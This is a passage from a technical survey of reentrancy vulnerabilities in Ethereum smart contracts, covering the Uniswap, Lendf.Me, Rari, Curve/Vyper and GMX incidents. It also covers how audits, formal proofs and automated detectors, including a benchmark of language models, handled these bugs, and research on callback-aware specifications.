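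Adams considered this acceptable because someone who designed a token to attack Uniswap could steal only the liquidity for that token, and ordinary ERC-20 tokens were safe. He was right that the damage would stay within one token's pool. But he wrongly assumed that a token that permits callbacks must have been built for an attack. A token's author may have a good reason to call outside code, and the thief may be a customer the author has never met.

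### The audit drops the assumption

ConsenSys Diligence audited the exchange soon afterwards and publicised the flaw in April 2019. It had probably found the flaw by the end of 2018, since a post that The Cryptonomist (2020) reproduced on the day of the attack said someone had described the vulnerability 16 months earlier.

ConsenSys Diligence's *Uniswap audit* considers a token whose `transferFrom` function calls an address under the trader's control. The ERC-20 standard permits this, so a token can comply with the standard without being well behaved in the sense the proof required. The audit examines `tokenToTokenInput`, which exchanges one token for another through ether. The function reads the reserves, calculates the value of the trader's tokens in ether, collects the tokens, and only then sends the ether on. The audit's example ignores fees and starts from the same reserves as above.

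| Moment | Tokens | Ether | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 tokens have arrived; the token transfer is still running | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 50 ether has left; the trade is complete | 200 | 50 | 10,000 |

The rule holds before and after the trade, but in the middle row the exchange still counts 50 ether that it owes the trader, so the product is double what it should be. *Pool Liquidity*, in the Uniswap v1 documentation, defines the reserves as the balances that the exchange holds, so the contract has no separate record that could correct the figure. If the token's code calls the exchange at this point, the exchange calculates a price from 200 tokens and 100 ether.

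A check that the product had not fallen would have passed here, because 20,000 is more than 10,000. Peter Borah's token contract had a similar weakness in 2016, when it accepted any surplus of ether without checking whose it was. Only the exact rule, that the product stays constant, fails in the middle row. A verifier using it would have needed to allow for fees, or it would also have rejected every honest trade.

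The function in the auditors' example is not among the four that Erins lists. Both of the verified trading functions take payment in ether, but the flaw appears when the exchange collects tokens. The verification therefore missed the bug in two of the ways described in the first section. It assumed that outside code was harmless, and it apparently did not cover the function that failed. Even without that assumption, a proof of the same four functions would not have examined that function.

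The auditors also checked whether any existing tokens could cause trouble. They used an automated tool to list every token tradable on Uniswap whose `transferFrom` function made a call, then read their code by hand. They found no pool worth attacking that just anyone could exploit. Several regulated tokens did call a controller, typically to check a customer's identity, but holders already had to trust the controller. ConsenSys Diligence recommended a lock on all trading functions and warned that adding ERC-777 tokens, a newer type, was unsafe. Its search covered only existing pools, and anyone could open a new one.

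### ERC-777, a standard with callbacks

A year before Uniswap launched, *ERC-777* (Dafflon, Baylina and Shababi, 2017) proposed a token standard that would improve on ERC-20 and remain compatible with it. Holders can register functions called hooks, which the token must call when their tokens move. A hook lets a contract react to a payment as soon as it arrives, or refuse it. Depositing tokens in a contract takes two steps with ERC-20, first authorising the contract and then having it collect the tokens, but only one with ERC-777.

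The ERC-777 standard requires a token to call the sender's hook, then update the balances, then call the recipient's hook. When someone sells ERC-777 tokens on Uniswap, the sender is the trader, so even a token that follows the standard exactly lets the trader run code in the middle of the trade.

The hook runs before the tokens have moved. In the example, the reserves would still be 100 and 100, and their product 10,000, so even an exact check of the rule at that moment would pass. ConsenSys Diligence nevertheless considered this order easier to exploit than the one in its example. By the time the hook runs, the exchange has already calculated how much ether to pay, and will pay that amount even if the reserves change before the transfer ends. A proof could expose this fault only by letting the reserves change during the call and checking the rule again after the trade.

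### The imBTC pool and Lendf.Me

On 18 April 2020 an attacker drained Uniswap's pool for imBTC, an ERC-777 token run by the company Tokenlon that represented bitcoin on Ethereum. The flaw was already "public, disclosed, and acknowledged", according to OpenZeppelin's *Exploiting Uniswap*. The Block's *Multicoin Capital-backed DeFi protocol dForce loses ~$25M total locked value* put the loss at around $300,000, while SiliconANGLE (2020) gave a range of $300,000 to $1.1 million.

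A much larger loss followed the next day at Lendf.Me, a lending service that had begun accepting imBTC as collateral in January. According to Tokenlon's timeline, reproduced in Security Boulevard's *A hacker's dream payday* (2020), Tokenlon suspended imBTC transfers on 18 April after the first attack and asked its partners, including Lendf.Me, to assess the risk. It resumed transfers at 17:00, after Lendf.Me and the others had confirmed that this was fine. At 09:28 the next morning, Lendf.Me reported a reentrancy attack. As with The DAO, people who knew about the danger had looked at their own contract and decided it was safe.

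Quantstamp's *How the dForce hacker used reentrancy to steal 25 million* traces the loss to Lendf.Me's deposit function, which calculated the customer's new collateral before collecting the tokens and recorded it afterwards. If the customer withdrew an earlier deposit during the transfer, the deposit function then overwrote the reduced record with the higher figure it had already calculated. Because of this cross-function reentrancy, Lendf.Me lent money against collateral it no longer held. Quantstamp dates the vulnerability to when Lendf.Me enabled imBTC. A token added after a contract's code was written can therefore make the contract unsafe, and a check of the code at launch would miss this unless it allowed for such tokens.

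Lendf.Me lost about $25 million over three hours, according to CoinDesk (2020). The thief returned nearly all of it within two days, after another exchange gave the thief's IP address to the authorities in Singapore. Mindao Yang, the founder of Lendf.Me's operator, dForce, said "This attack was my failure" in a statement quoted by Crowdfund Insider's *Huh? dForce Hacker Pilfers $25 Million in Crypto then Returns the Funds*.

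Others blamed the token standard. The Block's *Ethereum's ERC777 token standard faces scrutiny after $25M Open Finance exploits* (2020) argued that ERC-777 tokens are not vulnerable by themselves and become dangerous only in combination with certain contracts. Leighton Cusack, who ran a lottery service called PoolTogether, similarly said that people had built many financial contracts for ERC-20 and then used them with tokens that had a different risk profile. He also called the flaw "very trivial" from an auditor's point of view. That defence is fair to the standard, but one of ERC-777's selling points was its compatibility with ERC-20, which allowed the new tokens to be used in contracts written for the old ones. OpenZeppelin has since deprecated its version of ERC-777.

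### Whether the proof misled anyone

These events don't contradict Runtime Verification's proof, which assumed a well-behaved token. imBTC did not meet that assumption. The team had also warned Adams about reentrancy, without being asked, before any money was at stake.

The objection to a conditional proof is that readers can mistake it for an unconditional one. Uniswap's documentation states that the contract "passed a lightweight formal verification" and does not mention the assumption about tokens. The word "lightweight" hints at a limit but gives depositors little idea of what to look out for. To recognize the risk, someone putting money into the imBTC pool would have had to know that the proof depended on the token and that imBTC was the wrong kind. The Block pointed out that Etherscan, a popular site for looking up Ethereum contracts, labelled ERC-777 tokens as ERC-20.

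Still, there is little evidence that the proof misled anyone. Adams knew about the risk before the launch and accepted it, and the auditors published their warning a year before the theft. In March 2020, a month before the theft, Adams and colleagues wrote that the first version assumed token transfers could not trigger a reentrant call, and they named ERC-777 as an exception. The condition was well known among specialists, but the exchange did not enforce it, since anyone could add any token. Uniswap v1 cannot be upgraded, so by the time the auditors recommended a lock, it was too late to add one.

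### Uniswap v2 and its verification

The second version has that lock, which blocks reentry to every public function that changes the exchange's state. Adams and colleagues added it to support tokens like those with ERC-777 hooks.

Uniswap v2 also needed the lock because it calls outside code deliberately. In a "flash swap", a trader receives tokens first, uses them elsewhere, and pays by the end of the transaction. The exchange sends out the tokens, calls the trader's code, and then compares its balances with its last recorded reserves to see what it has received. If the product of the balances, adjusted for fees, is lower than before, the whole transaction reverts. The usual advice is to finish all updates before calling outside code. The exchange instead allows the product rule to fail while the trader's code runs, and relies on the lock and the final check to protect the pool.

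According to Uniswap's *Audits*, six engineers "reviewed and formally verified crucial components" of v2 between 8 January and 30 April 2020, a period that includes the imBTC attack. They wrote specifications for the core contracts and proved that the compiled bytecode met them. The proofs covered what a single call to each function does, but did not show that properties such as the constant-product rule hold across any series of calls.

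To simplify the work, the engineers again assumed a well-behaved token. They modelled every token as a copy of the plain ERC-20 code that Uniswap uses for its own pool shares, and stated that the proofs were valid only for tokens that behave the same way. They also left out the case in which a swap calls the trader's code. They proved that the lock is open at the start and end of every call and that calls fail while it is closed. They did not prove that a function closes it in between, and relied on reading the code and testing for that.

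The proof therefore excluded reentrancy a second time, though this contract was much better protected. The engineers argued informally that while the lock was closed, outside code could not change the recorded reserves, create or destroy pool shares, or take tokens from the pool. They found no way to break the rule with a reasonable token. Uniswap's page now describes the verification without mentioning these limits, and notes that the audit report is no longer at its original address.

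As far as the engineers knew, nobody had completed a full formal verification of an Ethereum contract that calls unknown code. They thought the lock would make one possible for v2. After such a call, the verifier could assign arbitrary values to everything the lock does not protect and leave the rest unchanged. They ran out of time before trying this.

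## Cross-function and read-only reentrancy after 2020, and why audits and detectors missed it

The engineers who verified Uniswap v2 relied on its lock to keep outside code away from the exchange's records. Other projects also relied on such locks, called reentrancy guards, but attackers still used reentrancy to take about $80 million from Rari Capital in 2022, $70 million from projects that used the exchange Curve in 2023, and $42 million from the exchange GMX in 2025. Rari had left one function without a lock, the compiler behind Curve's pools had produced faulty locks, and GMX's lock was on a different contract from the one that held the money. *Combating Reentrancy Bugs on Sharded Blockchains* (Marić, Künzler et al., 2025) also lists an $18 million loss at the lender Cream in 2021.

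### Rari: one unlocked function

Rari's Fuse platform let anyone open a pool for lending and borrowing tokens. On 1 April 2022, Rari announced that it had patched Fuse against known weaknesses in Compound, an older lending service. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Fei Protocol Incident*, the patch locked many functions but not `exitMarket`, which a customer calls to stop using an asset as collateral. A customer's code could therefore call `exitMarket` while Fuse was sending it ether, even with the lock on. Four weeks later an attacker did so, and The Block's *Hacker steals $80 million from Rari Capital's Fuse lending pools* (2022) put the loss at more than $80 million.

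This was cross-function reentrancy. A function that releases collateral must check what the borrower owes, and that record may be out of date during a payment. Rari had assumed it could tell which functions needed the lock. Following Sirer's 2016 advice to lock every function would have made that choice unnecessary.

Dedaub's *Rari Capital Vulnerability* describes an extensive internal review of Fuse around that time, which Rari's engineers carried out in response to an earlier flaw. Rari and its partner Fei also merged their bug bounties. It is less clear which firms had audited Fuse, or whether anyone had proved any properties of its code.

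### Values that are wrong only during a call

Curve runs pools in which people trade one token for another. Those who supply the tokens receive shares in the pool, and the function `get_virtual_price` returns the value of a share. Other projects used this value in their own contracts. On 14 April 2022, the auditing firm ChainSecurity warned Curve and the affected projects that in some pools the value could be wrong while someone was withdrawing liquidity. ChainSecurity published the details in *Curve LP Oracle Manipulation* (2022) only in October, after the teams had secured their projects.

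This is read-only reentrancy, and neither contract looks faulty by itself. A weak invariant about the pool would hold, and a lender that reads the price and acts on it works as its programmers intended. The mistake is to assume that a read-only function returns a correct value whenever anyone calls it.

Read-only reentrancy is hard to express in a proof about the lender alone. If the verifier lets the pool's price take any value, it will find that the lender can lose money, but so would any lender at an arbitrary price. If it assumes the price is correct, it rules out the bug by assumption. Somebody has to specify when the price the pool reports is reliable, and that condition involves both contracts.

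Uniswap's UniversalRouter had a related weakness. The router carries out a list of commands for a user, such as swapping tokens and then buying a digital collectible. It must not hold anything between transactions, because anyone can tell it to send out its contents. During a transaction, though, it may hold tokens that later commands will use. Dedaub's *Uniswap Reentrancy Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that some commands call outside code, which could take those tokens. "The router holds nothing" was a weak invariant because it was guaranteed only between transactions.

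Dedaub suggested a lock, and Uniswap deployed a corrected router. Uniswap rated the flaw high in impact but low in likelihood, and paid $40,000 for the report. It reasoned that a user who sends a collectible directly to an untrusted recipient has made a mistake, so only more complicated cases counted against the router. A proof would have needed that judgement about what users will do as an explicit assumption.

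### Vyper: separate locks where there should have been one

Curve wrote its pools in Vyper, a Python-like language for Ethereum contracts. Vyper has a built-in reentrancy guard. Programmers mark functions as `@nonreentrant` and give them a key, and functions with the same key should share one lock. The Vyper team explained in its post-mortem that three versions of the compiler gave each marked function its own lock regardless of the key. An attacker could not re-enter the function making the payment, but could enter another function that the programmer had meant to lock with it.

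The bug came from an attempt to fix other bugs. The team had been changing how the compiler assigns storage, and in version 0.2.14 a lock could be given the same storage location as an ordinary variable. In a contract from the investment service Yearn, for example, a lock shared its location with the management fee. A user noticed the problem when Yearn's tests of its guards failed. The team withdrew that version and moved the code that assigned the locks, but in the move it dropped a check on whether a key already had a lock.

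The compiler's report of its storage layout made the new bug harder to notice. It listed only one lock per key, because each new entry overwrote the previous one, and the extra locks appeared only as unused gaps. A developer who saw the gaps took them for wasted space and called them "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug". A second change completed the repair and added a test in which one locked function calls another with the same key. Vyper had not had such a test before, although the team says the only purpose of sharing a key is to provide protection across functions.

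Version 0.3.1 fixed the problem for new contracts in late 2021, after about four months. The team did not realise that contracts already in use were affected, and did not warn the projects running them. Attackers struck on 30 July 2023. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, estimates that they took $70 million and that friendly hackers reduced the final loss to about $52 million.

BlockSec's *Curve Incident* (2024) refers to "Innocent Source Code". An auditor reading Curve's code would have found the guards in the right places, and a proof about the source code would also have assumed that they worked. Reitwiessner had listed compiler bugs among the gaps in his 2016 sketch for this reason. A proof about the bytecode, such as Hirai's, does not depend on the compiler and could have exposed the fault if the property being proved covered callbacks into other functions.

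The compiler had received less scrutiny than the contracts that depended on it. ChainSecurity, which later advised the Vyper team, says in its *Vyper reentrancy post-mortem (July 2023 Curve exploit)* that it never reviewed the affected versions. The Vyper team's post-mortem mentions formal verification only among its plans, which include checking the compiler's output and writing a specification of the language.

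### GMX: a lock on the wrong contract

GMX lets people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In its first version, V1, the people who supplied the pool of funds held a token called GLP, priced at the pool's value divided by the number of GLP tokens. The pool's value included traders' unpaid losses on short positions, which are bets that a price will fall.

GMX calculated the combined loss on one asset from the total size of the shorts S, their average entry price A and the market price M:

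loss = S × (M − A) / A.

Suppose traders hold $1,000 of shorts with an average entry price of 100, and the market price is 110. Their loss is $100. If someone opens another $1,000 short at 110, that position has not lost anything, so the combined loss should stay at $100, and A has to rise to about 104.8 at the same time as S rises to $2,000. If S changes and A stays at 100, the formula gives a loss of $200, and GLP appears to be worth more than it is.

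Originally a single contract, the Vault, handled both. Sherlock's *GMX Exchange Hack Explained*, written with the security researcher Panprog, says that GMX could not upgrade the Vault when it changed its order system in 2022, so it moved the average price to a second contract. From then on, a manager contract was supposed to update the average price and then briefly open the Vault for trading. At other times, traders could not deal with the Vault directly.

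One type of order sent ether to the trader while the Vault was still open. The function had a guard, but BlockSec's *GMX Incident* (2026) explains that the guard blocked only calls back into the same contract. The trader's code could call the Vault directly and change S without changing A. GMX's design assumed that every trade reached the Vault through the manager, which was not true during that external call.

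GMX halted V1. About $42 million of the pool's $46 million had left the pool, and $40.1 million was recovered, according to GMX's *DISCUSSION*, a proposal for dividing up the recovered money. The proposal describes the person responsible as a user who disclosed a vulnerability, while DL News' *GMX exploiter returns stolen crypto after $42m hack* calls them an exploiter. DL News also reports that GMX warned projects that had copied V1's code to protect themselves.

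Rekt's *GMX*, by an anonymous author, says that ABDK audited V1's forerunner in 2021 and that Quantstamp audited the Vault in September 2022, but not the interactions that mattered here. GMX changed the code after the audits. Halborn's *Explained* and Rekt both trace the flaw to GMX's repair of an earlier bug, whose discovery had earned a $1 million reward from GMX in 2022. That bug also involved the size and average price of the shorts changing at different moments. Halborn says nobody audited the repair. Sherlock says instead that GMX made the 2022 changes to stop traders from exploiting advance knowledge of prices.

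Panprog suspects that many reviewers noticed the possibility of reentrancy and dismissed it. Anyone had been able to use the Vault directly before 2022, so renewed access looked harmless. Panprog says such findings "are often at most low severity and so might not be reported." This guess fits what happened at The DAO and Lendf.Me. A reviewer who asks what an attacker could steal has to think of the attack. It's easier to check whether S and A always change together, provided someone has written down that they must.

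GMX had used formal verification, but on other contracts. Certora's *GMX V2* (2023) covers proofs and manual review of the second version between June and August 2023. Code4rena's *Certora-GMX Formal Verification* (2024) describes a competition in which participants used the same verifier on GMX's system for a reward. GMX says V2 was unaffected, but this doesn't show that the proofs protected it, because the flaw was in V1's code.

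### What the detectors look for

Automated detectors are much cheaper than audits, and developers can run them after every change. The documentation for some detectors was incomplete, so Ressi and colleagues had to read the code to find out what rules those tools apply. One tool's published paper reported a reentrancy check that the program did not contain.

| Detector | What it reports as reentrancy |
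|---|---|
| Oyente | An external call that the function could reach again if it ran a second time before finishing |
| Mythril | A low-level call that forwards more than 2,300 gas, followed by a write to storage |
| Securify | A write to storage that depends on an earlier external call |
| Slither | Five variants of a broken checks-effects-interactions order, some of which count logged events or harmless changes |
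| Vandal | A call that forwards enough gas, has no lock and comes before a write to storage |

Oyente uses symbolic execution: it treats inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions under which the program reaches a given line. In the faulty withdrawal from the first section, the payment requires the customer's record to be above zero. The record is still 10 when a second call arrives, so the condition holds and Oyente reports the call. If the function sets the record to zero before paying, the condition fails and Oyente does not report the call.

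The other four rules are versions of "a write follows a call", which describes The DAO well. But releasing a lock also writes to storage after the call, so a tool that ignores locks will warn about every correctly locked function that makes such a call. Vandal avoids those warnings by accepting a lock as protection.

In the earlier example, only the withdrawal function is locked, so a customer can transfer credit to an accomplice during a payment. By their stated rules, neither Oyente nor Vandal should flag this contract. Oyente checks only whether the withdrawal can run again inside itself, which the lock prevents, and Vandal treats the lock as sufficient protection. Mythril's rule does flag the contract, but it also flags a version in which every function is locked. A programmer who has learned to ignore the warning on safe contracts will probably ignore it on this one too.

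Faulty Vyper contracts present the same difficulty because each function did have a lock, so a tool would have to compare the locks of different functions to find the fault. At GMX, it would have had to analyze more than the contract that made the payment, since the damaging change took place in the Vault. Grishchenko, Maffei and Schneidewind had already noted in *Foundations and Tools for the Static Analysis of Ethereum smart contracts* that most verification research dealt with single contracts, or with a few whose code was all available.

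Reading a stale value gives detectors even less of a pattern to match. The pool's price function writes nothing and makes no external call that hands over control. The lender does make a call and then a write, but it gets the price through a static call, which prevents the called contract from changing anything. Ressi and colleagues found that tools often treat static calls as harmless. A static call can't harm the pool, but the lender can still act on the wrong price it returns.

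### Analysers that claimed to be sound

Oyente's developers did not promise that a contract without warnings was safe, but *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly* (Schneidewind, Scherer and Maffei, 2020) identified four automatic analysers for Ethereum whose developers did, openly or by implication. One was EtherTrust, from the same research group as the paper. The paper reported soundness faults in the other three, Securify, ZEUS and NeuCheck.

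To prove that a contract never changes its storage after an external call, Securify checked that no instruction that writes to storage came after a call instruction. Schneidewind and colleagues rewrote a simplified DAO so that a library, a separate contract with shared code, cleared the customer's record. Ethereum lets a library change the storage of the contract that uses it. The rewritten DAO had no write instruction of its own, so it passed Securify's check, but an attacker could still empty it. The researchers found counterexamples to 13 of the 17 patterns in Securify's paper.

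They also found errors in how Securify prepares a contract for analysis. Compiled code uses jumps to move from place to place, and Securify first has to work out where each jump leads. When a destination depended on information from the blockchain, Securify reported no error and analysed a modified contract without jumps, so anything it proved applied to that contract rather than the original.

ZEUS distinguished between single-function and cross-function reentrancy and checked only for the former. Schneidewind and colleagues showed that analyzing a function alone can't always rule out even single-function reentrancy, because the function's safety can depend on what the rest of the contract can do. In their example, a lock protects the withdrawal function, but anyone can open the lock through a second public function. An attacker's code opens it during the payment and then enters the withdrawal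 again. ZEUS also classed every contract that lacked Solidity's `call` construct as safe, although a contract can hand over control in other ways, such as by calling a token's function directly.

NeuCheck looked in the source code for an assignment to a stored variable after a `call`. This test also misses the reentrancy in the version of the DAO that leaves its bookkeeping to a library.

Schneidewind and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, eThor, but anyone can check their counterexamples. They also supplied a proof connecting eThor's analysis to a formal model of Ethereum's virtual machine, which they had found missing elsewhere. The tool can prove that a contract, once re-entered, makes no further calls. They write that this property rules out reentrancy attacks. It does rule out repeated payments like those in The DAO attack, but the contract with a locked withdrawal function and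 an unlocked transfer function also has the property, because the lock blocks re-entry into the withdrawal function and the transfer function makes no calls. Even a sound tool can therefore prove this property for a contract that loses money. When Ressi and colleagues surveyed the field six years later, they listed eThor as not working.

### How the tools and language models scored

Ressi and colleagues tested 12 detectors based on formal methods, 10 machine-learning models and 9 language models. They used 432 real contracts, about 120 of them vulnerable, and their own 143 handcrafted contracts. The real contracts came from earlier collections whose makers said the labels had been checked by hand. Three of the researchers rechecked the labels and judged that 28 of the 145 contracts labeled reentrant were safe.

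Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of a tool's warnings that are right) and recall (the share of vulnerable contracts it warns about).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the handcrafted contracts, 71% of Slither's warnings were correct and it found 82% of the vulnerable contracts, which gives an F1 score of 0.76. F1 is low if either percentage is low.

| Tool or model | F1, real contracts | F1, handcrafted contracts |
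|---|---|---|
| Oyente+ (an updated Oyente) | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Mythril | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Securify | 0.65 | failed on all |
| Slither | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Vandal | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| CodeBERT (machine learning) | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| o3-mini | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The other language models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and Phi-4. In the paper's abstract, the best scores on real contracts are 0.87 for detectors and machine learning and 0.96 for language models. On the handcrafted contracts, they are 0.76 and 0.82. The detailed results include higher scores for Slither on the real contracts (0.92) and gpt-oss on the handcrafted ones (0.85).

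The comparison is also uneven because the commercial models' scores appear to be averages over vulnerable and safe contracts, while the detectors' scores count only success on vulnerable ones. Measured by the share of all contracts judged correctly, Slither (95%) and o3-mini (96%) were nearly equal on the real contracts. The gap was larger on the handcrafted contracts, where Slither reached 74%, o4-mini 82% and gpt-oss 87%.

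About half of the handcrafted contracts are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every contract would score about 0.67, the same as Mythril. Four of the 12 detectors could not process any of these contracts, which use a newer version of Solidity, and Vandal failed on 78% of them. Some of the low scores therefore reflect poor maintenance as much as bad detection rules.

The tools' errors also follow from their rules. Aderyn, Mythril and Oyente+ often misjudged contracts in which one function has a guard and another does not. Mythril, Oyente+ and Slither had trouble with read-only reentrancy, although only six of the handcrafted contracts involve it. The tools seldom agreed. The paper gives two figures, 78 and 38, for how many of the vulnerable real contracts at least six tools flagged, and even 78 leaves out about a third of them.

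The prompt helped the language models by giving them an informal version of the procedure the researchers had used to label the contracts, whereas each detector applied its own definition. A detector lost marks, for example, if it did not treat every delegated call (the kind that runs a library) as dangerous. Four of the commercial models, including o3-mini and o4-mini, had also helped the researchers find doubtful labels, and the researchers acknowledge that their help may partly explain o3-mini's high score. But the researchers ran the commercial models in spring 2025 and consider the results a lower limit on what newer models can do.

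A language model still gives only a verdict on one contract, without a proof, but it has the advantage of explaining that verdict. By reading the models' explanations, the researchers found nine contracts in the real-world set that they had mislabelled.

### What a cheap detector can be expected to find

Blaming a detector for missing GMX is somewhat unfair. Grishchenko and colleagues put Oyente in a separate class from verifiers because it is not designed to find every bug or avoid every false alarm. Another team called its similar tool a "bug catching approach". A developer can run such a program without writing a specification or understanding the theory. Slither found 95% of the vulnerable contracts in the real-world set, which is a very good result for little effort if a developer is about to publish a contract with The DAO's mistake.

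That figure does not estimate how many attacks Slither would prevent. Most of the real contracts use versions of Solidity from before 2020, and the researchers warn that the set does not represent Ethereum as a whole. Bugs that cause large losses are also more likely to be ones that detectors miss, because a project with tens of millions of dollars at stake has probably run a detector and fixed what it found. Rari, Curve and GMX had all taken precautions against the familiar attack.

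Careful reading finds more reentrancy bugs. Marić and colleagues reviewed early versions of 15 critical contracts on the Internet Computer, a blockchain on which a contract handles other requests while it waits for a reply. Experts had written the contracts, but 10 of the 15 had reentrancy bugs of medium or high severity. In a simplified example from the paper, a contract that issues bitcoin-backed tokens asks a ledger to create the tokens and only afterwards records that it has used the customer's deposit. If a second request from the same customer arrives in between, the contract issues the tokens twice. The same code would be safe on Ethereum, because the ledger is trustworthy and never calls back.

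## Specifications that allow for callbacks, 2018 to 2021

Rari, Curve and GMX used locks to block callbacks, but each lock left some callbacks possible. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups worked on what a prover should verify about the callbacks themselves. One group wanted proof that callbacks never change a contract's final state. Another allowed such changes but set limits on them. Two more restricted how programmers write the code so that harmful callbacks can't happen.

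### Callbacks that make no difference

In *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts* (2018), Abraham, Golan-Gueta and colleagues call a run of a contract effectively callback-free if some run without callbacks starts and ends with the contract's own data and balance in the same states. The run without callbacks may make its calls in a different order and involve different outside code. A contract is effectively callback-free if all its possible runs are.

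Their example is a simplified DAO with the faulty withdrawal from the first section. It holds 200 ether, 100 from an attacker and 100 from an honest investor. After a nested withdrawal by the attacker, it has no ether but still owes the honest investor 100. This run fails the test because no run without callbacks can end in that state. Without callbacks, every deposit and withdrawal changes the balance and the total owed by the same amount.

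If the function clears the record before it pays, the nested withdrawal reads a record of zero and pays nothing, and the contract ends with 100 ether and a debt of 100. Two withdrawals made one after the other end in the same state, so this run passes.

Once someone has proved the property for a contract, a verifier can prove invariants as if no callbacks occurred. It can model an external call as a step that returns an unknown value and leaves the contract's own data unchanged. The same assumption hid the bug in the first section, but here a proof justifies it. The method works only for weak invariants. It does not help with read-only reentrancy, such as when a lender reads a pool's price halfway through a withdrawal. The read changes nothing in the pool, so the pool still passes the check.

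### Replaying Ethereum's history

Abraham and colleagues proved that no program can decide in general whether even one recorded run has the property, so they checked a stricter condition borrowed from databases. Two pieces of code conflict if both use the same variable and at least one writes to it. A run meets the condition if every callback can be moved to before or after the call it interrupted without changing the order of any conflicting pieces.

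In the faulty withdrawal, the callback cannot move to after the outer call, because it reads the attacker's record, which the outer call later clears. It also cannot move to before the outer call, because it changes the balance that the outer call has already read, so the check reports the run. In the corrected version, nothing happens after the payment, so the callback can move to the end.

The group built the check into a program that processes Ethereum's transactions and replayed every transaction from July 2015 to June 2017. Of about 96.4 million executions, 284,332 contained callbacks and 3,321 failed the check. The DAO accounted for 3,296 of the failures. Most of the others came from copies of it, a contract with a similar flaw, and exercises that demonstrated the attack. The only legitimate contracts that failed were from a company called Ambisafe, and they stored the caller's address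 as a kind of lock. The paper reports ten such executions in its text but nine in its list of contracts. The check slowed the replay by 3.4%.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that Ethereum could have run the check all along and stopped the DAO theft without a hard fork. That is plausible, and the check is less restrictive than Sirer's proposal to block callbacks by default. But 99% of the failures came from a single contract, so the experiment is better evidence that the check raises few false alarms than that it catches many kinds of bug. The records also end more than a year before Uniswap launched.

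### A proof for every run

A check on live transactions can stop an attack, but developers would rather know whether a contract is vulnerable before they publish it. *Taming callbacks for smart contract modularity* (2020) presented the first method for proving that callbacks make no difference in any run of a contract. The method works on bytecode and uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. If the proof fails, the solver can produce a counterexample. The researchers applied the method to real contracts, including some of the 150 most active on Ethereum.

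*Relaxed Effective Callback Freedom* (Albert, Grossman and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis that splits a function at its external call. For each function that outside code might call back, the solver tests whether running it before the first part, or after the second, gives the same result as running it during the call. Sometimes one of the pieces can be dropped instead, for instance because a lock makes the callback fail. If the analysis can remove every callback from the middle in this way, the contract passes. The analysis can ignore callbacks inside callbacks, because a contract that fails with these also fails with simple ones.

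The solver compares results, so it accepts more than the check on live transactions does. In one small example, a number x starts at 0, the function adds 1, and a callback adds 5. The run ends with x at 6. Running the two functions separately ends at 10 in one order and at 6 in the other, which adds the 5 first. The solver accepts the run because it needs only one order to give the same result. A test for conflicts would not allow the two additions to be swapped, because both read and write x.

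### A solvent contract that fails the test

Albert and colleagues concede that their earlier condition is "a rather severe semantical constraint". Their example is a bank-like contract that pays before it clears the record and has a lock on withdrawals but not on deposits.

The contract from the first section holds 100 and owes one customer 10 and the others 90. The customer withdraws 10, and during the payment the customer's code deposits 5. The customer's recorded balance rises to 15, and then the withdrawal sets it to zero. The contract now holds 95 and owes 90. The customer has lost 5 and nobody else has lost anything. But no run without callbacks produces such a surplus, so the contract isn't effectively callback-free.

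In the relaxed version, the programmer supplies an ordering of states. Here one state is at least as good as another if the records and the lock are the same and the contract holds at least as much money. The proof must show that every run with callbacks ends at least as well as some run without them. In the example, the run with callbacks leaves 95, which is at least as good as the 90 left by depositing 5 and then withdrawing 15. Given such a proof, if every run without callbacks leaves the contract able to pay its debts, every run with callbacks does too.

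Any code that runs next must also preserve the ordering. Albert and colleagues give a program in which every simple callback is harmless under the chosen ordering, but a callback inside a callback is not. Their method therefore checks that each part of the code preserves the ordering. The larger drawback is that a person now has to specify which outcomes are harmless, whereas the original property needed no specification.

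### Conditions that compare two states

In *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification*, Bräm, Eilers and colleagues present 2Vyper, a verifier that assumes callbacks can do anything the contract's code permits. The programmer specifies what callbacks can never change.

Ordinary preconditions are of little use for this. A verifier normally checks that every caller meets a function's precondition, but on Ethereum anyone can call a public function from unverified code. For the same reason, the verifier has no postcondition to rely on when the contract calls outside code. It can still assume, as in Reitwiessner's proof, that outside code changes a contract's data only by running the contract's own functions.

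2Vyper therefore divides each function into segments of code between external calls. The programmer writes conditions that compare the state at the start of a segment with the state at its end. The paper's main example is an auction in which outbid bidders can withdraw their money.

| Condition | Where it must hold | Example from the auction | Can the verifier assume it across an external call? |
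|---|---|---|---|
| Segment constraint | Over every segment | Only the beneficiary can end the auction | No |
| Transitive segment constraint | Over every segment, and over any series of them | Once the auction has ended, it stays ended | Yes |
| Function constraint | Over every whole function, and over any series of them | If the lock is on at the start, nothing changes | Yes |

The function that ends the auction sets a flag, `ended`, and then pays the beneficiary. To prove that the flag is still set when the function returns, the verifier must know that no callback can clear it. The programmer writes

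old(ended) ⇒ ended,

where "old" refers to the earlier state. 2Vyper checks this for every segment of the contract. Since the condition also holds over any series of segments, it holds across the payment, whatever the beneficiary's code does. Reitwiessner had already asked for transitive conditions in 2016, but 2Vyper checks that they are.

The rule that only the beneficiary can end the auction doesn't chain in this way, because several people may call the contract during one external call, and one of them may be the beneficiary.

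For the lock, the condition has to apply to whole functions rather than segments, because a segment that releases the lock and then changes something would violate "if the lock is on, nothing changes". A callback always runs a function from its beginning, where the auction checks the lock and reverts if it is on. So if the contract makes an external call with the lock on, the verifier can treat the contract's data as unchanged afterwards. The engineers who verified Uniswap v2 had hoped to reason in much the same way but ran out of time.

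The programmer can also state an invariant about a single state, for example that the auction's balance covers all outstanding refunds plus the highest bid. 2Vyper checks this invariant at the end of each segment, including segments that end just before an external call. In the paper's simplified code, the invariant is true just before the auction pays the beneficiary but may be false while the beneficiary's code runs, because the function clears the highest bid only after the payment. The lock makes this harmless for the auction itself.

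### Invariants about two contracts

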